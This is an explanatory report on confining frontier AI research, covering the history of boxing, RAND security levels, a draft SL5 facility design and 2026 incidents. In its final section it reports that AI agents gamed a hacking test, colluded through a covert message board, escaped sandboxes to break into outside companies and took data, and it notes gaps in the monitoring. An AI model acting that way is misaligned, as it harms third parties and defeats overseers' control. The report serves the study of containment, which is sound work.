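# Confining research on the way to superintelligence, and the case for a coordinated secure project

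## What does it mean to confine AI research, and why is it proposed now?

Confining AI research means limiting what an AI system under development can reach or affect outside the facility where it is built and tested. The limit may be physical, such as an air gap, which means that the computer system has no network connection to the outside world. It may also be in software, such as a sandbox, a computing environment walled off from other systems. Many authors call this "containment" or "boxing". Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use "confinement" only for restrictions in the AI's own hardware or software, and "containment" to also cover what the rest of society does to stop an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. Current proposals go beyond this narrow sense of "confinement" because they include guarded buildings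 and vetted staff.

The proposal to confine AI research comes from worry about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Even the strongest models inside the leading companies have not reached that level, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some people want the research that leads to superintelligence to happen in secured facilities cut off from the outside world, under a coordinated effort instead of competing companies.

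### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. Developers build a model in stages, and how much it can affect the outside world varies a good deal between stages.

Training starts with an enormous body of text and other data. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and software compares the prediction with the real continuation. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that its next prediction is a little closer. At this point the model has almost no means of acting, since its predictions go only to the training software.

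Reinforcement learning changes that, because the model now attempts tasks and receives a reward when it passes a test. Training then adjusts its weights to favour whatever earned the reward. To become good at programming or research, a model has to write programs, run them and use tools. It therefore acts many thousands of times during training, and the quality of the sandbox determines how far the effects of those actions can spread. Mills calls this method one of the main drivers of recent progress and also a source of risk, because more capable systems get better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails when that earns a higher score.

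Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. Evaluators give the model tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves, and some of those tasks deliberately require dangerous skills. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a problem with testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Developers learn what such a system can do and what its goals are mainly by testing it, so they may not know whether a test is safe until they have run it. If the system is capable enough to find unknown flaws in the test environment, that test may be unsafe.

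The next stage is internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own work, whether or not it later releases the model to the public. Of the stages before release, this one gives the model the widest access, because useful work inside a company requires access to the company's code and machines. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the sequence of stages supports this. A rule that only forbids release takes effect after the model has spent months running programs, so confinement would have to begin with reinforcement learning at the latest.

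### Three aims in the word "secure"

People who call an AI project secure may mean that it prevents the AI system from escaping, keeps thieves out, or stops research knowledge from spreading. The measures for these aims overlap, but much less than readers might expect from the use of one word for all three.

A sandbox that blocks every outgoing connection while a model is being tested helps contain the system, but it doesn't stop an employee from taking a copy of the weights, which gives whoever holds it the model. It also doesn't stop a researcher from joining a rival and explaining the training method there.

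Encrypting the stored weights guards against theft, since an intruder who copies the file cannot read it. But the company must decrypt the weights to run the model, and encryption does not restrict the running model's internet access or make its training method more secret.

A ban on publishing that method, or on discussing it with friends at other companies, is meant to keep knowledge of it from spreading, so that rivals have to find the method themselves. The ban does not close network connections or secure servers.

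Some measures, such as an air gap, hinder both remote thieves and the AI system inside. But Babcock and colleagues note that an air gap does not by itself protect the test hardware or the integrity of the testers' records. A company can truthfully describe excellent defences against foreign spies while its models have open internet access.

### From a dishonest program to a bunker

The difference between keeping intruders out and keeping something in was recognised before modern AI. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described it for ordinary software in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which imagines a customer running somebody else's program on private data. Computer designers already knew fairly well how to stop such a program from reading files the customer had not handed over, but it might still secretly pass the data it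 was given to the program's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a calculation error, which at least leaves wrong answers as evidence.

Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. In one of his examples, the program's owner has to receive a bill, and the figures on it can carry a coded message. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but he judged it "quite impractical", since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can give information away. As a workable rule, he proposed that any program the confined one calls must be either confined too or trusted by the customer. The trusted program then has to block every channel through which data could get out. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all such channels in a system of even moderate complexity, and he suggested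 capping the amount of leakage as a cheaper option for customers who could tolerate some.

Both difficulties carry over to AI. Isolating a system makes it less useful, and nobody can be sure that the list of exits is complete. AI is harder to confine than Lampson's program in one respect. His program leaked because a dishonest owner had written it to leak, but a capable AI system might find a way out that no human planned, and once out it could take actions as well as pass on data.

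Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist and one of the three who wrote on AGI containment in 2016, traces the problem of confining AI back to Lampson. In *The AI containment problem*, he doubts that anyone can confine an AI securely for long. He still favours trying, because the attempt may give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

In the early 2000s the debate turned to the people who guard the box. A common suggestion was to keep the AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that an AI well above human intelligence would persuade someone to let it out. He tested this by role-play in March and July 2002, playing the AI while a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and would receive $10 ($20 in the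 second test) for not giving in. Babcock and colleagues report that Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers to release him and that other people later repeated the result. The games made the gatekeeper part of the security problem, although the players kept their conversations secret, the sums were tiny, and Yudkowsky himself describes the outcomes as strictly anecdotal evidence.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed boxing among "capability control methods", which limit what an AI can do rather than shape what it aims at. Others are stunting, which restricts the AI's faculties or information, and tripwires, which shut the system down if it crosses a set boundary. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on these methods, comments that boxing seems to stall a superintelligence without letting people use it fully, so an unconstrained AI can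 overtake the boxed one as soon as another developer is less careful. It adds that this may be too gloomy, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a free one, or might help its keepers reach a more stable situation.

Babcock and colleagues approached the same problem by looking at how much containment hinders a project. They sorted measures into light (about as much bother as adopting a software library), medium (a noticeable loss of performance or convenience) and heavy (a severe hindrance to developing or using the system). Earlier proposals had been heavy, and they thought these too burdensome for competing projects. They considered light measures enough for the research of 2016, but expected them to fall short for systems that had shown an ability to improve themselves.

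The best-known remark on the subject comes from Ilya Sutskever, who told his team in 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes the quote from *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao, which *The Atlantic* excerpted. The attribution looks fairly solid, because Hao heard about the remark from people who were present. Two other sources confirmed that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker, according to the part of the excerpt quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered Fortune's request for comment.

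According to Hetzner and Ivanova, Sutskever reasoned that governments everywhere would covet the technology and that its makers would need protection. The bunker, which scientists could choose whether to enter, would have sheltered them from the outside world while the AI was released. The remark therefore belongs with the measures that keep intruders out. People sometimes cite it as an early plan to lock up a dangerous machine, but it is at most weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI in 2023 intended to confine a model.

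### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of this history, confinement was a thought experiment about machines that did not exist. That has changed because AI systems now do a good part of the work of building AI, and the leading companies hold models much stronger than the ones they sell.

The *Technical primer* published by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, on 30 November 2026 describes how people and AI agents divide the work of AI research. The agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI systems took over those tasks too, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The institute sees a danger that,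 on the way there, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards, and another that each generation of models would have more influence over the next.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Volume of code is a rough proxy for research progress, and Anthropic adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Researchers disagree about how far the trend will go. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, grew out of an expert workshop in July 2025 and records both consensus and disagreement on this question.

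Other evidence suggests that AI's research abilities are more limited. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. These are early results from a new test and cover only one technique, but they measure invention, which counts of shipped code leave out. Together, these sources suggest that AI speeds up research a great deal but does not yet run it. The speedup is enough to make confinement relevant, because a model that carries out experiments on a company's own systems can affect a great deal whether or not its ideas are original.

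The gap between internal and public models is the newer of the two developments. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe such models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. The sources are anonymous, and "difficult to control" could mean anything from a nuisance to an emergency. But stronger models certainly exist, since a mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst security incidents of the year.

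Staff at both companies are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. The company itself would then be the only barrier between the strongest AI systems and everyone else. The leaders of the two companies have meanwhile spoken in favour of a different remedy, slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written about pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

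### The proposal and its two claims

In its strongest form, the proposal is roughly as follows. Nobody can yet establish that a model near or above human ability in research is safe, and such a model increasingly shapes its own successor. Until someone can, mistakes will be correctable only if the model's access to the outside world is limited. Developers should therefore do this research, from reinforcement learning onwards, in facilities where a model can access only what its operators allow. People would examine results before releasing them, and would give the model more access as evidence of its safety builds up. Because this is slow and expensive, a company that did it alone would fall behind less careful rivals, whose unconfined systems would then create the danger it was trying to avoid. The main developers, perhaps with their governments, should therefore do the work jointly or under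 common limits, so that nobody gains by skipping the precautions.

That argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that confinement is worth having, which depends on whether the barriers would contain very capable systems and how much useful research could still be done behind them. The second is that a coordinated effort can achieve it, which depends on what companies and states would agree to and whether they would keep their agreements.

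A security engineer might accept the claim about confinement and press for better sandboxes at every company, but think a joint project unrealistic. Someone else might welcome a joint project because it would make pacing possible, but expect any confinement to fail against a real superintelligence. The comment in the Bostrom reading group and the argument by Babcock and colleagues both link the two claims through competition: the heavier the confinement, the less likely a developer in a race is to adopt it. If light measures were enough, most of this case for coordination would disappear.

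## What would a confined research facility look like?

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed design so far for a confined research facility. It deals mainly with the theft of model weights, but many of its measures would also confine an AI system, and older research on confinement fills some of its gaps. Together they describe something like a data centre built to an intelligence agency's rules.

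### How strong the walls have to be

The designer of a confined facility first has to decide which attackers it should keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, covers this question for the theft of weights. RAND's researchers interviewed some 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 to 5. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponding to the five classes of attacker. It placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

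| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A software interface to the weights that resists copying, two independent security layers |
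| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, no personal devices near the weights, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as likely to defeat their attackers, but says only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would defeat most of its attackers.

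In mid-2024 RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 yet. It saw no way to use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Engineers still had to develop several of the measures SL5 required, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND had left out any measure that required novel research, so development time was a bigger obstacle than missing science.

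The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The top of the scale will therefore remain informed guesswork until somebody builds an SL5 system and attacks it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, places the leading companies at roughly SL3.

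The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, started work in March 2025 and wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, which is when the case for confinement is strongest. They count a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, as a kind of insider threat. They expect the defences against spies to help a good deal against misaligned models, but this first version includes no measures specifically for them.

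MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to prepare the hardware, software, staff and buildings, and leave the decision to use them for later. Foresight Institute's short profile *Lisa Thiergart* describes a second purpose of the task force's work, which is to contain the risk of losing control of a model and so allow more time for alignment research.

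### Site, hardware and network

The outermost layer is the building. Thiergart and colleagues start from the American rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. They divide a site into Red Zones, where staff and machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A Red Zone has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, no windows unless safety codes require them, and interlocking doors at every entrance to stop anyone from following an authorised person in. Cameras, microphones and all wireless equipment stay outside.

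Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that a skilled eavesdropper can interpret. The racks that hold the strongest models therefore need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The shielding is one of the few measures in the draft aimed partly at the AI system itself, because an advanced model might be able to vary these emissions on purpose to communicate.

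The chips are another barrier. In many servers, an intruder who takes over the main processor may also be able to read the memory of the attached AI chips, including the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that block such access, decrypt data only internally, and run only code with an approved digital signature. Chips now on sale do part of this at best. These features add little to daily work, but they have to be planned far ahead. A chipmaker must include them before it finalises a design, so a company that decides late cannot make up the delay by spending more.

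An air gap separates the whole research network from the internet. The network may link several sites by encrypted lines. Each line uses two encryption devices from different makers in series, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Inside the network is a smaller, stricter area called a weight enclave. It contains only the model's weights and the programs that need direct access to them, such as the software that trains or runs the model. Each enclave has to fit in one building.

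Researchers and AI agents working behind an air gap cannot use the live internet. They can still bring in outside data, but all of it goes first to a separate staging area. Software there screens it for material planted to corrupt a model, and people review what the software flags. According to the draft, nobody can yet reliably detect such material when the attacker is sophisticated.

The one-building rule may be a greater burden than the air gap. Enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other by network, so large transfers between them must go on encrypted disks. A company that spreads a training run over several sites would have to change its methods or stop doing so. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites could do their reinforcement learning separately and exchange updates by courier once a day. They call this idea speculative, list the question as open, and ask for better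 suggestions.

### Sandboxes

A model that does research has to run programs it has just written, and nobody can review them all first. The SL5 design runs these programs only in sandboxes with few privileges, outside the weight enclave but still on the isolated network, where a mistake can do less damage.

The design of such a sandbox depends on what the system inside might do. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues considered that an AGI might tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet, or persuade its developers to do something dangerous. A container therefore has to keep the system in and also protect the test results from tampering. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides the task into seven subproblems: the threat model, the trade-off between security and usability, the mechanisms, the information to withhold, the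 human factors, the tripwires, and what happens when one part fails.

Babcock and colleagues examined major sandboxing products and reported that security researchers had found critical flaws in all of them within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products would contain a smarter-than-human system. They advised developers to combine different kinds of products, so that a flaw in one doesn't compromise the others, and to add alarms that detect an escape attempt before it gets past every layer. Confinement is harder than usual for AI work because a large model runs on many machines at once, and the software that drives AI chips is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware.

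Babcock and colleagues grade containment measures as light, medium or heavy. Light measures include firewalls and ordinary sandboxes. Medium measures include specialised hardware, a second team that supervises in real time and practises with drills, and preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy measures include running the system as an encrypted computation or putting its data centre somewhere very hard to reach. Most of the SL5 design would count as medium or heavy. Babcock and colleagues expected responsible researchers to accept medium measures, but not heavy ones. They also warned that if a container is awkward to use, a researcher may break a safeguard to get around a limitation.

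They recommended that developers withhold information that could help an AI escape, such as books on psychology, negotiation and computer security. That advice is out of date, because current frontier models learn from enormous collections of text that include all of this material. A facility can still keep the details of its own defences out of the training data, which is a much smaller requirement.

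### What may come out, and who reads it

Even in a well-confined facility, people have to read some of the model's output, or there is no point in running it. Yampolskiy adopts Lampson's distinction between legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, and covert channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the speed of a cooling fan. Shielding and sandboxes are meant to close covert channels, so the legitimate channel needs separate rules.

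The protocol Yampolskiy (2011) proposes in *Leakproofing the singularity* is among the strictest for confining an AI. It defines levels of communication with the AI, and higher levels restrict both inputs and outputs more tightly, according to the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024). Yampolskiy would let people ask the AI only "safe questions". A person could answer such a question without the AI, each possible answer is equally likely to be right, and the answer is so short that it leaves little room for a hidden message.

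In his example, researchers have two possible routes to a cure for cancer and ask the AI which to test first. The reply is one bit of information, and a wrong answer only delays the cure by three years. A group of experts would review each question in advance. Twenty such answers carry only as much information as two or three letters of text, which is too little for a speech, a program or an explanation of a result. The protocol is therefore useless for most of the research that a company would want from the system.

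Other writers tried to get more use out of a confined question-answering system, called an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as safer than unconfined AI but not particularly safe, since they could still manipulate people, who may also come to depend on their answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) presents two designs to reduce the danger of manipulation. A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that people already know or strongly suspect to be safe. A counterfactual oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, so it has no motive to manipulate the reader. Both designs suit separate questions better than open-ended research, in which each result determines the next experiment.

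The SL5 design instead bases its limit on how long it would take to copy the weights. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile, even if nobody noticed the theft. If the weights fill two terabytes and the cap is 10 kilobytes per second, or roughly 1,700 words of English per second, a thief would need 200 million seconds, which is more than six years.

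But a model that does research produces a lot of text. Ten thousand copies working in parallel, each writing 50 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) per second, produce two megabytes per second. A cap loose enough to allow that would also let the weights be sent out in under twelve days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and letting out only results, or having the model send out short plans that weaker models carry out. RAND's experts debated such caps heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful, with few drawbacks in practice, while others thought them ineffective and bound to severely harm legitimate work.

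Even a tight bandwidth cap protects little besides the weights. At 10 kilobytes per second, a persuasive letter or the central idea of a new training method can get out in less than a second. Someone who worries mainly about manipulation would want a limit much closer to Yampolskiy's, and would have to accept far less research.

### Staff

Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five tiers by their access to the strongest models and to critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. Employees in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts, and the company also interviews applicants for the top two tiers and their references. The top tier consists of weight custodians, who accept restrictions on the work they may do after leaving. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve sensitive operations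 on the weights.

Only top-tier staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This could be one of the most burdensome rules in the draft, because every terminal on the isolated network is in a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule means an ordinary researcher needs either top-tier clearance or an escort for the whole working day. A company could give more people top-tier clearance, but that would defeat the aim of keeping the tier small.

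Private vetting also has limits, because a company can use only sources it can lawfully access. The draft leaves open how to screen people who are not American citizens, and whether privacy law in states such as California permits the monitoring it calls for. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed help with vetting among the ways defence, energy and intelligence agencies could assist willing AI companies. The article argues that this help would be particularly valuable for keeping foreign employees working on frontier models, since officials had earlier raised the idea of barring them.

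Babcock and colleagues thought the human side of confinement was easier than ordinary corporate security in one respect, because few people need to deal with the AI directly and the project can choose and train them carefully. But those few would face a system that might be very persuasive, and one of them might release it because they believed it was right.

None of this keeps research knowledge inside for long, and a confined project should expect its ideas to leak sooner than its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to techniques and design know-how, and identifies 44 ways they can leak. A company can guard its weights in one place, but RAND considers know-how far harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a glance at a screen may be enough to pass some of it on.

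### Staged tests, alarms and shutdown

The philosopher David Chalmers, whose work prompted Yampolskiy's protocol, suggested keeping an AI in a simulated world until people understood how it tends to behave. A confined facility would apply the same principle in smaller steps. Evaluators would test the model after each small increase in access, and it would get no more until the results were in. For this to work, the developer has to decide before each test which results would be unacceptable. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for developers, includes a method for deciding this and a commitment to be ready for serious incidents.

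A model may also become dangerous between tests. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) adapts the layered defenses of nuclear power plants to this problem. When detectors in a reactor register a rise in neutrons, emergency rods drop in to absorb them. If the rods fail, operators pump in water, and the last defenses are the outer shell and an exclusion zone. The equivalent layers for AI are, in order, a fail-safe design, circuit breakers that trip when the system turns against its owners or starts to improve itself, isolation, and a means of stopping an AI that has already escaped. In both cases, the early layers have to provide most of the protection.

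Turchin also calculates that if each use of a powerful AI carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is about 90 percent (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). Imperfect barriers may therefore be good enough for a system that people use rarely. The argument fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model acts so often. Over 100,000 uses at the same odds, the chance of avoiding an error falls below 1 in 20,000. The calculation also treats errors as independent accidents, whereas a system that plans could behave well until it had a good opportunity to misbehave.

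Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires, which react to events such as code running where it should not, from semantic ones, which react to the content of the system's plans. The main drawback of both kinds is false alarms. Each false alarm interrupts an expensive run, and after several, developers may start to ignore the tripwire or switch it off.

The SL5 draft provides for suspending a suspect employee's access, and gives guards five minutes to respond where secret material lies in the open. RAND's SL5 puts security ahead of keeping systems running, so nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. A breakdown could last much longer than elsewhere as a result. The SL5 draft has no rule about who may halt a training run because of the model's behaviour, or about what evidence would allow the run to restart.

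### The comparison with biosafety levels

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes have worked under graded containment for decades, and Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on this approach in 2023. The United States uses four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 covers agents such as the hepatitis B virus, and staff do any work likely to produce a spray inside a ventilated cabinet. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and adds double doors and an inward flow of air. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets, in a separate building or an isolated part of one.

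The biosafety comparison is useful because a laboratory assesses the microbe and the planned procedure and chooses the level before starting work. RAND's scale grades the attacker, so somebody still has to decide which model needs which level. Following the biosafety example would mean deciding before training starts, when the company has not yet spent the money and has less reason to rationalize a lenient answer.

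That is also when the company knows least about the model. A microbiologist can usually look up what an organism does because it has already made people or animals ill, but there are no such records for a model that does not exist yet. The model's abilities also grow during the work, so a confinement level that was right in the first week may be too low by the tenth. Biological laboratories partly solve this problem by handling an unfamiliar agent that closely resembles a level 4 one at level 4 until they know more. AI companies could similarly train every new frontier model under the strictest confinement available and relax it as test results come in, although this would be expensive for the models that turn out to be harmless.

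The other difference is harder to address. A capable model might behave well during an inspection or look for a careless employee, and it may have written some of the software that runs its own laboratory. A virus cannot plan, so a filter that stops it today will stop it tomorrow if the filter is intact. Biosafety engineers can also test that filter with harmless particles of the right size, but there is no harmless stand-in for a system more capable than any that people have tested.

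### One training run, from first code to a decision on release

Suppose a company has built a facility to the SL5 draft, with added precautions from the confinement literature, and now wants to train a new frontier model.

A researcher writes the training code at a terminal in a Red Zone, with an escort if she lacks the top clearance. She can test it on small models that need no enclave, but she cannot open the weights of the company's strongest models. A data team collects text in the staging area. Its members may handle the data but have no access to the training code or the weights, and only material that passes screening goes on to the isolated network.

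When the code is ready, other engineers test it. Two authorised people, one of them a custodian, then approve it for a digital signature. After that, the researcher must repeat the process to change any of it. The draft bans interactive programming inside the enclave, so a mistake that would take ten minutes to correct in an ordinary company may take a day or more. Researchers will probably complain about this delay most during a run that lasts for months.

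The first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text, takes place entirely inside the enclave. The chips check the signature before they run anything. Custodians, always working in pairs, may start, pause or back up the run. The researcher receives a few measurements through the capped link, which she uses to see whether the model is still improving. She has no more access to the weights than before.

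In reinforcement learning, the model begins to act. Its weights stay in the enclave, but the programs it writes may not run there, so the enclave sends the text of each one through the capped link to a sandbox, which returns the result. This traffic is heavy, so the company has to choose between a looser cap and slower training. Sandbox engineers may inspect, reset and shut down the sandboxes, but they may not alter the weights or the rewards. If a tripwire goes off, the sandbox stops automatically and two custodians pause the run until someone has found the cause.

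At fixed points the custodians save a version of the model for testing. Evaluators who do not report to the research team give it tasks through an interface, and outside assessors join them under escort. Both groups may read its answers and the activity records, which are kept on machines that the model cannot write to, but they never handle the weights. Researchers who study the model's internal workings need the weights for their analysis, so they submit signed programs and receive only the results. If the model shows a dangerous ability that the current barriers were not designed for, the company either stops training while it strengthens them or goes back to an earlier version.

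If the results are acceptable, internal deployment starts with a handful of researchers and short tasks. The model can propose and run experiments in the sandboxes, and people examine anything before it leaves the isolated network. As evidence builds up, the company admits more users, allows longer tasks and grants the model more privileges. It makes one change at a time so that it can tell which one caused a problem.

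Releasing a model is awkward because the public can't reach any machine on the isolated network. The company could keep the model inside and publish only the results it has checked, or train a weaker model for sale. If it wants to sell access to the model itself, it has to move a copy of the weights to a data centre with an internet connection, and RAND thought in 2024 that protecting a model at SL5 while the public uses it still needed more research. The draft sets out in detail who may handle the weights but lets the company choose among these options. The researchers have an interest in releasing their model, so someone outside their team who has the evaluators' full findings should make the decision. If that person agrees, two custodians approve the transfer, and how well the copy is confined then depends on the data centre where it runs.

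## What do the leading companies do now, and has it held?

None of the leading companies works in a facility of that kind yet. In 2026 they trained and tested their strongest models in software sandboxes, many of which had some path to other systems. That year, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outsiders' computers. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies. California and New York require AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, as Booth explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to report what happened in July.

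### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July incident grew out of training runs that OpenAI began in May and June for research models it did not intend to release. For many of the tasks, OpenAI had turned off internet access and any means for the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. On 12 May, one of them left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the service became a message board. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May.

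An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the next stage did not know what it meant. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it broke down. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The company then went back to testing its models' hacking skills. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

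The tests included ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of them correctly, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for solutions on outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Starting on the weekend of 11 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents built on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private test data into a public dataset. The following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

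Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It announced the attack on 16 July and, as Booth reports, went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. Mills reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) that Sam Altman nevertheless considers it the most severe incident OpenAI has seen.

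OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. During one of the training runs behind the main model, complicated attempts at cheating became more frequent and earned rewards, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat later. Much of the attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because most of the agents already had the right answer. They had read about the test online and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. A few agents wrote that the break-in was unethical and took no part. Another hesitated, then joined in after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

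OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it used by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It made that estimate with hindsight, after studying the incident closely. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It had left these out to measure what the models could do without them.

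### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have had internet access, and it stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine and that it had no internet access. An outside testing firm called Irregular ran the test environment, which had an open connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

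The first search missed a set of records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

| Model | Effect on real systems | Conduct as signs grew that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |
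| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that 15 systems installed within about an hour, then got into a security firm's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and carried on |
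| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

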